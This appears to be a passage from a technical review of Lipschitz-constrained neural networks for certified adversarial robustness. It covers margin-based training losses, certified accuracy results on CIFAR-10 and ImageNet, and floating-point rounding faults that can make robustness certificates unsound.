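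*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) keeps the dot product but divides it by $d$ instead of $\sqrt d$. Token size is measured by the root mean square (RMS) of the token's entries. A token with RMS at most 1 has Euclidean length at most $\sqrt d$, so the dot product of two such tokens lies between $-d$ and $d$. Dividing by $d$ keeps the scores between −1 and 1, and attention then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 3 in its queries, keys and values. This bound holds only while the activations stay within the RMS limit.

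They also removed layer normalisation and changed the residual connections. In a network with $N$ layers, each block computes

$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x+\frac1N\,F(x),$$

which is 1-Lipschitz whenever $F$ is.

The weight matrices must be constrained throughout training, and LipsFormer does not do this. Newhouse and colleagues trained with Muon, an optimiser whose updates have a small, known spectral norm, so one step can raise a weight matrix's norm by at most a known amount. After each step they applied either spectral normalisation or a "soft cap". The soft cap replaces each singular value $\sigma$ with $\tau = \sigma-\alpha\sigma^3$, then replaces $\tau$ with $\tau+\alpha\tau^3$. This lowers large singular values and barely affects small ones, and a suitable $\alpha$ keeps the norm below a chosen limit.

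On a small network for CIFAR-10, this method gave a Lipschitz bound of 15.2, compared with 7,619 for ordinary training at the same clean accuracy of 45%. The constrained network also kept more of its accuracy under attack. A transformer with two million parameters, trained to predict Shakespeare's text, had a bound below 2 and reached a lower loss than a published baseline, though that baseline may not have been well tuned.

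The results were much less favourable for a 145-million-parameter transformer trained on internet text. The table shows the share of next tokens that each version predicted correctly.

| Limit on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 (soft cap) | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16, with four times the training data | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |
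| Unconstrained baseline | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |

These bounds use the largest RMS of any token as their norm, so they are not comparable with ℓ2 constants for images. But a bound of 10²⁶⁴ would be useless for certification in any norm. When weight norms are allowed to exceed 1, the worst-case activations grow from layer to layer, and the bound for attention grows with them. The observed activations were tiny by comparison, which suggests that the true constant is far smaller than the bound. The constraints did make training more stable, since the same architecture diverged without them. They also removed the need for layer normalisation. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

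## Training for large margins and the certified accuracy reached

In a 1-Lipschitz network the certified radius is the margin divided by $\sqrt2$, and nothing in the design of the layers makes the margins large. That depends on the training loss. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy,

$$-\log p_y,\qquad p_y=\frac{e^{F_y(x)}}{\sum_i e^{F_i(x)}},$$

where $y$ is the correct class and $p_y$ the probability that softmax assigns to it. Cross-entropy falls as the correct logit moves ahead of the others, but it gives no special weight to the margin at which a certificate reaches a given radius.

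With $L=1$, certifying an image at a radius of 36/255 requires a margin of about 0.2. With two classes, raising an image's margin from 0.01 to 0.2 lowers the loss by 0.09 and certifies the image at that radius. Raising another image's margin from 1.0 to 1.39 lowers the loss by the same amount, although that image was already certified at five times the required radius.

Training often has to choose between such gains because margins compete. Take two images of different classes at distance $D$, both classified correctly. The lead of the first image's class over the second's is at least $M(x)$ at the first image and at most $-M(x')$ at the second. It can change by at most $\sqrt2LD$ in between, so

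$$M(x)+M(x')\le\sqrt2\,L\,D.$$

The scale of the logits matters even more. Suppose an image has a certified radius of 0.05. If $L=1$, its margin is 0.07 and the two-class loss is 0.66, so training keeps pushing. If we multiply the logits by 128 before computing the loss, the margin becomes 9.05 and the loss drops to about 0.0001. The radius is still 0.05, but training has almost no reason left to enlarge it. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, measured the effect on CIFAR-10 by training networks with the Lipschitz constant fixed at different values:

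| Lipschitz constant | Clean accuracy | CRA at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% |
| 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% |
| 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% |
| 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% |
| 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% |

At $L=128$ all the certificates are valid, but hardly any reach a radius of 36/255. The same would be true of a 1-Lipschitz network whose logits are multiplied by 128 before the loss. At the other end of the table, the loss requires such large margins that the network misclassifies more than a third of the images.

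### Losses with a target radius

In this section $M(x)$ is the correct class's lead over the best rival, so it is negative when the prediction is wrong. An image counts towards CRA at $\epsilon$ when $M(x)$ exceeds $\sqrt2L\epsilon$. The hinge loss penalises exactly the shortfall:

$$\max\big(0,\ \sqrt2L\epsilon-M(x)\big).$$

It is zero for every image that already has its certificate, so those images stop influencing the weights.

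Lipschitz-margin training, which Tsuzuku and colleagues introduced in 2018, adds $\sqrt2L\epsilon$ to every wrong logit before applying cross-entropy. To reach a low loss, the network therefore has to classify the image correctly even after the worst change in the logits that the Lipschitz constant $L$ allows for a perturbation of size $\epsilon$.

Adding a constant to all the wrong logits has the same effect on softmax as subtracting it from the correct one. Prach and Lampert, who developed the AOL layer, made this offset $m$ adjustable in 2022 and added a temperature $\tau$. As Brau and colleagues present it, the loss is $\tau$ times the cross-entropy of the logits after subtracting $m$ from the correct one and dividing all of them by $\tau$, which works out to

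$$\tau\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{(F_j(x)-F_y(x)+m)/\tau}\Big).$$

As $\tau$ approaches zero, this becomes the hinge loss $\max(0,m-M(x))$. At higher temperatures, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows well beyond $m$. Brau and colleagues note that a higher temperature raises CRA at large radii but lowers clean accuracy, the same trade-off as in the table above.

GloRo, the method of Leino and colleagues, trains the network together with its extra output for "no certified answer". If $j$ is the predicted class, this extra class receives the score

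$$F_\bot(x)=\max_{i\neq j}\big(F_i(x)+\epsilon K_{ij}\big),$$

where $K_{ij}$ is the constant for that pair of classes. The extra class wins exactly when the prediction has no certificate at $\epsilon$. Training applies ordinary cross-entropy to all the scores, and since the extra class is never the correct label, a prediction without a certificate counts as an error.

GloRo lets each layer's Lipschitz constant change during training. It computes $K_{ij}$ from the current weights at each step, so gradient descent can lower the loss by widening the leads or by shrinking the constants. To save time, each update runs only a few steps of power iteration, starting from the previous result. The estimate may therefore be too low during training, but the guarantee still holds if the final constants come from a converged computation. On CIFAR-10, the product bound was above ten million for a network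 with standard training and 15.8 for a GloRo network. A search for the steepest slope in the GloRo network found 11.0, so its bound had little slack.

Leino and colleagues got better results from a two-term variant of the loss. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy without the extra class. The second measures how much the predicted probabilities change when the extra class is added. A weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between accuracy and certification.

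### Many classes and limited margins

The score of GloRo's extra class depends on only one competing class at a time, the runner-up. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, found that the runner-up changes often when there are many classes. During the first 100 epochs on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it differed from the previous epoch's for more than 30% of the images, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10. Lowering the runner-up's score can let another class take its place, and the next epoch may reverse the progress.

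Their loss, EMMA (Efficient Margin Maximization), raises all the rivals at once, each by its own amount:

$$-\log\frac{e^{F_y(x)}}{\sum_i e^{F_i(x)+\tilde\epsilon_iK_{yi}}},\qquad \tilde\epsilon_i=\min\Big(\epsilon,\ \max\Big(0,\ \frac{F_y(x)-F_i(x)}{K_{yi}}\Big)\Big).$$

The fraction inside $\tilde\epsilon_i$ is the radius already certified against class $i$. If the network ranks class $i$ above the correct class, $\tilde\epsilon_i$ is zero and class $i$ contributes to the loss as in plain cross-entropy. If the correct class leads but the radius is below $\epsilon$, the amount added to class $i$ raises it to a tie with the correct class. Once the radius exceeds $\epsilon$, the added amount stays at $\epsilon K_{yi}$. For each rival class, training therefore works on accuracy first and then on the radius. The gradient has to treat $\tilde\epsilon_i$ as a constant, because otherwise the tie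 would cancel $F_i$ from the loss.

EMMA's gain over GloRo's two-term loss grew with the number of classes. On LiResNet, certified robust accuracy at radius 36/255 rose from 66.2% to 66.3% on CIFAR-10, from 37.3% to 37.8% on CIFAR-100 and from 28.8% to 30.3% on Tiny-ImageNet. The differences are small but fit the explanation. The later LipNeXt model still uses EMMA.

Lai and colleagues dealt with images whose margins are already large. An earlier method, certificate regularisation, subtracts $\gamma\max(M(x),0)$ from the cross-entropy. Its reward per unit of margin is the same at a margin of 2 as at 0.1, so easy images keep absorbing effort that harder ones could use. It also switches on abruptly when a prediction becomes correct. Logit annealing instead fades out as the margin grows:

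$$-T(1-p_y)^\beta\log p_y,$$

where $p_y$ comes from softmax after subtracting an offset $\xi$ from the correct logit and dividing all the logits by $T$. The usual settings are $T=0.75$, $\xi=2$ and $\beta=5$. The factor $(1-p_y)^\beta$ is close to 1 for a difficult image and close to 0 for an easy one.

Lai and colleagues justify this with a theorem about Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random signs. They show that if the complexity is low, the average margin loss in training cannot be much below the test error. This does not show that margins are limited in a network with a low test error. The limit set by the distance between images is more direct evidence, as is their observation that no training image in their experiments had a margin above 2, even with a larger $\gamma$.

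On a small CIFAR-10 network, replacing plain cross-entropy with logit annealing lowered clean accuracy from 77.5% to 76.9% but raised CRA from 62.1% to 63.4% at 36/255 and from 29.2% to 32.6% at 108/255. In BRONet, the larger network that Lai and colleagues built from BRO layers, the same change raised CRA on ImageNet at all three usual radii but lowered it on CIFAR-10 at 108/255 from 43.0% to 42.5%.

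### An example with three classes

Suppose a network with $L=1$ scores a picture of a cat as 0.9 for "cat", 0.8 for "dog" and 0.1 for "truck". The margin is 0.1 and the certified radius 0.07, half of 36/255. Lipschitz-margin training with $\epsilon$ = 36/255 adds 0.2 to both wrong logits, which puts "dog" ahead at 1.0. The loss is

$$\log\big(1+e^{1.0-0.9}+e^{0.3-0.9}\big)=\log 2.654\approx0.98,$$

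compared with 0.86 for plain cross-entropy.

The table gives the value of each loss for this picture and its pull on the margin, meaning the rate at which the loss falls as the "cat" logit rises. The last two columns repeat the calculation with the "cat" logit at 1.8 (a margin of 1) and at 2.8 (a margin of 2). For GloRo and EMMA, every pair of classes has the constant $\sqrt2$.

| Loss | Value, margin 0.1 | Pull, margin 0.1 | Pull, margin 1 | Pull, margin 2 |
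|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Hinge | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Offset 0.2, temperature 1 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Offset 0.2, temperature 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.0003 | 0.00 |
| GloRo | 1.24 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| EMMA | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Logit annealing | 1.66 | 1.31 | 0.97 | 0.16 |

The values in the first column are on different scales, so the useful comparison is along each row. At a margin of 1, which corresponds to a radius of 0.71, the hinge loss has zero gradient and the low-temperature loss has almost none, while plain cross-entropy keeps more than half its initial gradient. Logit annealing keeps most of its gradient up to a margin of 1, because its offset of 2 corresponds to a radius of 1.41, and the gradient then drops steeply.

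### Choosing the constant by calibration

All these losses require someone to choose a scale, either through $L$ or through the temperature. Chiron and colleagues proposed Lipschitz Scaling Training (LiST), which sets the scale automatically by calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match its accuracy, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A common way to calibrate a trained classifier is to divide its logits by a number $T$, chosen to fit the probabilities to held-out images. An overconfident network needs $T>1$.

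Rescaling after training leaves the certified radii unchanged, so LiST applies the correction during training instead. After each epoch it computes the best $T$ on a held-out tenth of the training images and updates the constraint:

$$L\leftarrow L/T.$$

Early in training the network is underconfident, so $L$ rises. Later it becomes overconfident and $L$ falls, until $T$ settles at 1. On CIFAR-10, starting values from 0.01 to 10 led to final constants of around 35, within 3% of each other. LiST then fixes $L$ and returns the held-out images to the training set, which added at most 0.6 points of accuracy or CRA.

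The resulting network was well calibrated, with an average gap of 0.8 points between confidence and accuracy, but it was not especially good for certification. Its clean accuracy was 86.6% and its CRA at 36/255 was 34.5%, or 25.8% in a separate set of runs with the same method. The fixed constant of 4 had given a CRA of 62.1%. More data can lower CRA further, because the calibrated constant rises with the size of the training set. Going from 10,000 to 50,000 images raised the constant from 15.7 to 34.7 and lowered CRA from 37.6% to 25.8%. Adding an offset of 3 to the loss moved LiST to 76.9% clean accuracy and 63.1% CRA while keeping it calibrated. Calibration therefore leaves one less setting to tune, but someone still has to decide how much clean accuracy to give up for certified accuracy.

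### Certified accuracy from 2021 to 2026

In 2021, Leino and colleagues reached a CRA of 58.4% on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 with GloRo. *LipNeXt* now appears to report the highest figures for Lipschitz networks. The table compares them with figures for earlier networks, which are named after their layers or architectures. All the networks were trained without generated images. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photographs, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of much larger ones.

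| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Clean | CRA, 36/255 | CRA, 72/255 | CRA, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cayley (2021) | 21M | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| | AOL (2022) | 136M | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| | SLL (2023) | 236M | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| | BRONet (2025) | 68M | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| | LipNeXt (2026) | 64M | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
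| | LipNeXt (2026) | 256M | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68M | 54.3% | 40.2% | 29.1% | 20.3% |
| | LipNeXt | 256M | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | 75M | 41.2% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.1% |
| | LipNeXt | 256M | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet | LiResNet (2023) | 86M | 45.6% | 35.0% | – | – |
| | BRONet | 86M | 49.3% | 37.6% | 27.9% | 19.6% |
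| | LipNeXt | 2B | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – |

On CIFAR-10 at 108/255, AOL still leads with 49.0%, and SLL also beats both versions of LipNeXt. AOL's clean accuracy is about ten points lower than the smaller LipNeXt's, but its accuracy drops by only 22.6 points between clean inputs and the largest radius, compared with 35.6 for the smaller LipNeXt. A loss that encourages larger margins would be expected to produce this pattern, so AOL's lead may come more from its training settings than from its layers.

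LipNeXt's lead on Tiny-ImageNet is smaller than it appears in the table. *LipNeXt* lists 26.2% certified accuracy for the LiResNet architecture, but Hu and colleagues had already reported 30.6% in 2023 with a 49-million-parameter LiResNet. LipNeXt improves on that higher figure by 4.4 points.

Hu and colleagues were the first to report deterministic certificates on ImageNet. Earlier methods with orthogonal filters did not easily fit into memory at 224 × 224 pixels. For the larger radius $\epsilon=1$, which is customary in work on randomised smoothing, *LipNeXt* reports a separate two-billion-parameter network with 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% CRA. A LiResNet trained for that radius had reached 18.8% clean accuracy and 14.2% CRA. Each LipNeXt was trained for its own radius, so the 57.0% clean accuracy and the 22.4% CRA at $\epsilon=1$ come from different networks.

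### What larger networks add

Depth did not help the older designs. When Hu and colleagues deepened a plain convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from six blocks to twelve, its CRA fell from 64.0% to 59.2%, and training failed to converge with eighteen blocks. A conventional residual network stayed at about 60% at all three depths. The CRA of LiResNet, whose linear residual blocks have much tighter bounds, rose slightly, from 65.5% to 66.6%.

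*LipNeXt* tests the effect of scale more systematically, on 400 of the ImageNet classes at $\epsilon=1$. With 32 layers, widening the network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and CRA from 22.9% to 30.0%. The number of parameters grows with the square of the width, so the widest network had sixteen times as many as the narrowest, and CRA rose by a little under two points per doubling of parameters. Gains from depth levelled off sooner. At a width of 2,048, CRA rose from 22.4% with 8 layers to 26.2% with 32, but was only 26.8% with 128. Among networks with one billion parameters, 32 layers worked best.

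On all 1,000 classes, increasing the parameters from one billion to two billion raised CRA by 0.9 points at $\epsilon=36/255$ and 1.3 points at $\epsilon=1$, and doubled the training time. Scaling is feasible partly because LipNeXt can train with 16-bit numbers. LiResNet occasionally overflowed in that format, and BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers at higher precision.

On the small datasets, enlarging a network can lower its CRA. Quadrupling the parameters of LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points but lowered CRA at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. *LipNeXt* attributes such losses to robust overfitting, in which robustness on test images declines as the network fits the training set more closely. Researchers usually counter this by training on more data.

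### Generated training images

Extra images can come from a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into pictures resembling its training data. If the model sees only the original training set, it adds no outside photographs and reveals nothing about the test set. Hu and colleagues gained about three points of CRA this way on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Later work used more and better images. These are the changes for BRONet:

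| Dataset | Generated images | Clean | CRA, 36/255 | CRA, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4 million | 81.6% → 87.2% | 70.6% → 78.3% | 42.5% → 54.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 million | 54.3% → 61.6% | 40.2% → 49.1% | 20.3% → 27.2% |
| ImageNet | 2 million | 49.3% → 52.3% | 37.6% → 40.7% | 19.6% → 21.6% |

Some of the gain may come from other settings that changed at the same time, such as larger batches. Trained with generated images, a LipNeXt of 512 million parameters reached 92.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, with a CRA of 81.7% at 36/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. The last figure is well above the 49.0% that AOL reached without extra data.

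Data made more difference than the type of layer. Lai and colleagues tested seven kinds of Lipschitz layer in the same architecture, with the same loss and four million generated images. CRA on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. LOT scored lowest, but it needed so much memory that its network had two backbone layers, compared with twelve for BRO.

Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 measurement by Prach and Lampert in which each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set raised CRA by about five points. Going from 50,000 images to four million is more than six doublings, so at that rate BRONet should have gained over 30 points, but it gained about eight. Either generated images help much less than real ones, or the gain per doubling shrinks as the set grows. Even at the full rate, each further five points would require as many new images as the set already contains.

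### Comparison with randomised smoothing

Leino and colleagues compared GloRo with smoothing at equal radii in 2021, and neither method was ahead throughout:

| Dataset and radius | GloRo, CRA | Smoothing, CRA |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.7% | 97.4% |
| MNIST, 1.58 | 62.8% | 59.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 58.4% | 64.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | 22.4% | 16.9% |

LipNeXt's 73.2% on CIFAR-10 is well above the smoothing figure in this table, but smoothing has also improved, with newer versions using a diffusion model to remove the added noise before classification. In 2023, Hu and colleagues acknowledged that smoothing had a higher reported CRA on ImageNet than their Lipschitz result of 35.0% at the same radius. *LipNeXt* has since raised the Lipschitz figure by about six points, but it compares the two methods only on computation and type of guarantee, so it does not establish that Lipschitz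 methods now match smoothing's accuracy. Zhang and colleagues still count both among the leading methods for ℓ2 certificates.

The difference in computing time is clearer. GloRo certified the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in 0.4 seconds, while smoothing took more than ten hours. Hu and colleagues certified all 50,000 ImageNet validation images in under a minute, while papers on smoothing usually report results on about 500 of them. With 500 images, the standard error is about two percentage points, so small differences between smoothing results on ImageNet may be due to chance.

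### Certificates and attacks on the same network

Lai and colleagues also ran AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, against a 37-million-parameter BRONet. Each cell below gives CRA first, then accuracy under attack.

| Dataset | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 69.9% / 76.1% | 55.3% / 69.7% | 40.4% / 62.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40.0% / 47.3% | 28.7% / 41.0% | 19.4% / 35.5% |
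| Tiny-ImageNet | 29.2% / 36.3% | 19.7% / 31.7% | 12.3% / 27.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the gap grows from 6.2 points at the smallest radius to 22.2 at the largest. Some images in the gap may be vulnerable to a better attack, and others may be robust but have certificates too small to prove it.

On all three datasets, about as many images are still classified correctly under AutoAttack at 72/255 as are certified at 36/255. If AutoAttack rarely misses a successful perturbation, this suggests that certified radii near 36/255 are typically about half the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

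The gap between certified and empirical robustness can be far wider when the loss leaves the margins small. In Chiron and colleagues' experiments, the network with $L=128$ had certified robustness at radius 36/255 for only 0.8% of the images, yet 32.8% survived AutoAttack at 0.5, more than three times that radius. An image that withstands every perturbation up to 0.5 also withstands the smaller ones, so the certificates cover almost none of this network's apparent robustness.

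The 68-million-parameter BRONet kept only 21.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, which allows much longer perturbations. Lai and colleagues also list networks trained specifically for ℓ∞ certificates. The best has a CRA of 35.3% at that limit but classifies only 52.0% of unperturbed images correctly.

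## Rounding errors and faulty certificates

The margin theorem is about real numbers, but networks and certifiers run in floating point, which keeps only a fixed number of binary digits. Single precision, the usual format for networks, keeps 24. Just above 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, it can represent only even numbers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ therefore comes out as 0, while the same sum reordered as 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives the correct answer, 1. A network's output can therefore depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers.

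A certificate can be wrong for several reasons. The certifier may underestimate a spectral norm, for example by stopping power iteration too early. This error can occur even in exact arithmetic. Rounding in the certifier's own calculation can make the radius too large. Rounding in the network can also change a prediction within a radius that would be correct if the network ran in exact arithmetic.

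### Faults in GloRo's code

In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) describe three faults in the reference code for GloRo. The most serious is in the rescaling step of power iteration, where the code divided the vector by its length plus 10⁻⁹ to avoid dividing by zero. In a layer with very small weights, the length before rescaling could itself be below 10⁻⁹. The vector then shrank at every step, and the estimated norm came out too low.

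To demonstrate this, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network with 98.45% clean accuracy, then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. These changes cancel, so the network's true Lipschitz constant stayed essentially the same, but the smaller weights triggered the fault. GloRo's code reported a CRA of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, whereas the network that Leino and colleagues had trained for robustness reached only 62.8%. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the test images that the code had certified.

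Another fault was that, when computing the score for "no certified answer", the code left out every class tied for the highest logit instead of only the predicted class. If all the logits are equal, no class remains for comparison, and the code certifies the prediction at any radius even though the input lies on the decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can find such inputs by gradient descent. The remaining fault comes from rounding alone. In a toy network with weights of about 10⁻³⁸, the computed Lipschitz constants rounded to zero, so the code certified every input at every radius.

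Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in tool for checking proofs about programs. They proved that if their program certifies an output at radius $\epsilon$, no input within $\epsilon$ of the original receives a different prediction, provided the network itself runs in exact arithmetic. The program uses Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above, and stores numbers as exact fractions. It rounds square roots upwards and adds a bound on any error from shortening the fractions. The proof assumes a few standard facts about matrices, such as that the Frobenius norm is at least the spectral norm.

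On an MNIST network trained for robustness with GloRo, the verified program certified 95.74% of the test images at a radius of 0.3, and GloRo's code certified 95.76%. On a CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 0.141, the difference was 0.3 percentage points. The faults therefore seem to matter little for networks that nobody has tampered with. However, computing with exact fractions is slow. Bounding the norms took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network, though certifying each output afterwards took about 8 milliseconds.

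### Rounding in the certifier

*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) showed that an attacker can exploit even tiny rounding errors in a certified radius. For a two-class linear classifier, the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary is exactly $|w\cdot x+b|/\|w\|$. If the computed value is slightly too large, some inputs lie within the certified radius but across the boundary. The attack moves $x$ by the computed radius straight towards the boundary, then tries thousands of neighbouring floating-point vectors.

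Against random linear classifiers with enough inputs, this attack worked about half the time when Jin and colleagues measured the perturbation in ordinary floating point, and about 5% of the time when they required its true length to be within the radius. On linear classifiers trained on MNIST, the highest success rates were 23% under the first condition and 0.16% under the second.

The rounding error grows with the number of operations and the size of the numbers, so subtracting a small constant from every radius is not a safe remedy. The error was in the 13th decimal place for one MNIST image, but Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier for which it reached about 1,000. Their remedy is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit, and after every operation rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up. The lower limit of the final interval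 is a valid radius for the real-number classifier. With this change, the attack on random linear classifiers never succeeded.

### Rounding in the network

Even a certifier that makes no errors can issue a false certificate if the network's own calculations are rounded. For example, a network that computes $(x+2^{24})-2^{24}$ outputs $x$ in exact arithmetic, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. In single precision, it outputs 0 for $x=1$ but 2 for the next larger number, $1+2^{-23}$. The output changes by 2 when the input changes by about 10⁻⁷, so the Lipschitz bound of 1 does not hold for the network as it runs.

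Lipschitz bounds usually overestimate a network's sensitivity, and this slack might have been enough to absorb rounding errors. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this on the verified certifier and its three networks, for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Each search started from a test image, found a point across the decision boundary, and repeatedly halved the line between them. It looked for two points that the single-precision network classified differently even though one point's certificate covered the other.

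Murray collected 30 such pairs for each network, so the slack does not make the certificates valid. But the radii were only about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. In half precision, a 16-bit format with 11 significant bits, they were about 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³.

In a second search, Murray used PGD on test images certified at the usual radii of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141, looking within the radius of each for another valid image that the network classified differently, and found none. PGD can miss counterexamples, but the result is plausible because rounding errors in these networks are tiny and most certified images have larger margins than certification requires.

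An attacker who controls the weights can change this. Murray altered the networks so that the values inside them became very large and the added amounts cancelled at the output, as 2²⁴ does in the example above. In exact arithmetic, this barely affects the predictions and leaves the Lipschitz constants unchanged. But in floating point, rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers and remain after the large numbers cancel.

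The altered MNIST network's clean accuracy was 98.33%, down from 98.40%. The verified certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3, but for 24 of them Murray found an image within that radius that the network classified differently. The same search refuted 204 certificates on Fashion-MNIST (2.5%) and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9%). The true numbers of faulty certificates may be higher.

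### A certificate that allows for rounding

Murray's repair keeps the Lipschitz constant of the real-number network and separately bounds how far rounding can move the outputs, for every input within $\epsilon$ of $x$. Let $\hat F$ be the computed logits, $c$ the predicted class and $K_{cj}$ the constant for the pair of classes $c$ and $j$. The new check requires, for every rival $j$,

$$\hat F_c(x)-\hat F_j(x)>K_{cj}\,\epsilon+E_j(x,0)+E_j(x,\epsilon).$$

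Here $E_j(x,0)$ bounds the rounding error in the lead of $c$ over $j$ at $x$, and $E_j(x,\epsilon)$ bounds it anywhere in the ball. The proof needs both because it uses the computed lead at $x$ to bound the exact lead there, then the Lipschitz constant to bound the exact lead at another point $x'$, and finally bounds the computed lead at $x'$. For example, if the computed lead is 0.50 and $K_{cj}\epsilon$ is 0.40, the check succeeds when each rounding bound is 0.03 but fails when each is 0.06.

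Murray computes these bounds layer by layer. Let $r_{\ell-1}$ be an upper bound on the length of the exact vector entering layer $\ell$, and $D_{\ell-1}$ a bound on how far the computed vector can be from it. Apart from small terms and those for the biases, a ReLU layer with $n$ inputs gives

$$D_\ell\approx\|W_\ell\|\,D_{\ell-1}+(n+1)\,u\,\big\|\,|W_\ell|\,\big\|\,r_{\ell-1},$$

where $u=2^{-24}$ is the largest relative rounding error of one single-precision operation and $|W_\ell|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. The first term is the earlier error, stretched by the layer, and the second is the layer's own rounding error. Unusually large values inside the network raise $r$ and therefore the rounding bound. The method also checks that no number can exceed the largest one the format can represent.

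The new certifier rejected every false certificate that Murray had found, and certified nothing on the altered networks at the usual radii. The table gives CRA on unaltered networks to show how much this protection reduces it. EMNIST is a dataset of handwritten characters. The last two columns are for ERAN, an existing verifier that also accounts for rounding.

| Network and ℓ2 radius | Exact arithmetic | Murray's check | Murray's check with measurements | ERAN, exact arithmetic | ERAN, single precision |
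|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% | 97.1% | 96.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.25 | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% | 49.4% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% | 41.3% | 3.0% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes, 0.3 | 75.4% | 74.5% | 75.0% | 74.5% | 52.1% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes, 0.3 | 71.3% | 68.3% | 70.1% | 54.5% | 0.7% |

The measurements come from running the network again in double precision, which keeps 53 significant bits. They show how large the values inside the network are at $x$ and how much the single-precision values differ from them, so they can replace some of the worst-case bounds.

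Accounting for rounding errors loses few certificates except on CIFAR-10. Murray attributes the CIFAR-10 losses to the length of the input vector, because the rounding bound grows with that length, while the change that the certificate has to cover grows only with $\epsilon$. The longest input in the ball has length about $207\epsilon$ for CIFAR-10 but only $35\epsilon$ for the 62-class EMNIST network, which has the same hidden layers. Since PGD found no counterexample for any certified CIFAR-10 image, most of the lost certificates were probably correct.

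The new certifier is also much faster than the verified one. Murray runs Gram iteration in double precision and adds a bound on its rounding errors, which reduces the time to compute norms for CIFAR-10 from many hours to about 20 seconds. Certifying an input then takes 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop.

ERAN tracks the range of values through the network and adds an allowance for rounding at each multiplication. These allowances build up through the layers, whereas Murray's method subtracts a single total from the margin. ERAN handles ℓ∞ perturbations, so Murray gave it the easier task of certifying an ℓ∞ box that fits inside the ℓ2 ball. ERAN's single-precision mode certified almost nothing on four of the five networks, so the table uses a modified version that allows for less rounding than a strict guarantee requires. Even this version lost most of its certificates on three networks, and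 it took 92 to 547 milliseconds per input on a graphics processor. In double precision, neither tool lost any certificates to rounding.

### What remains unverified

Murray checked the mathematical results in Rocq, a proof assistant, but the certifier itself is a Python program without a formal proof. On the three networks from Tobler and colleagues, its exact-arithmetic part reproduces the verified program's results. The certifier handles only dense ReLU networks. Murray expects the theory to also cover zero-padded convolutions, but residual connections would need extra terms.

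The guarantee also depends on how the hardware and software do arithmetic. TensorFlow, for example, replaces extremely small single-precision numbers with zero. Murray extends the theory to this case on paper, but not in Rocq. The theory does not cover specialised routines that merge several operations.

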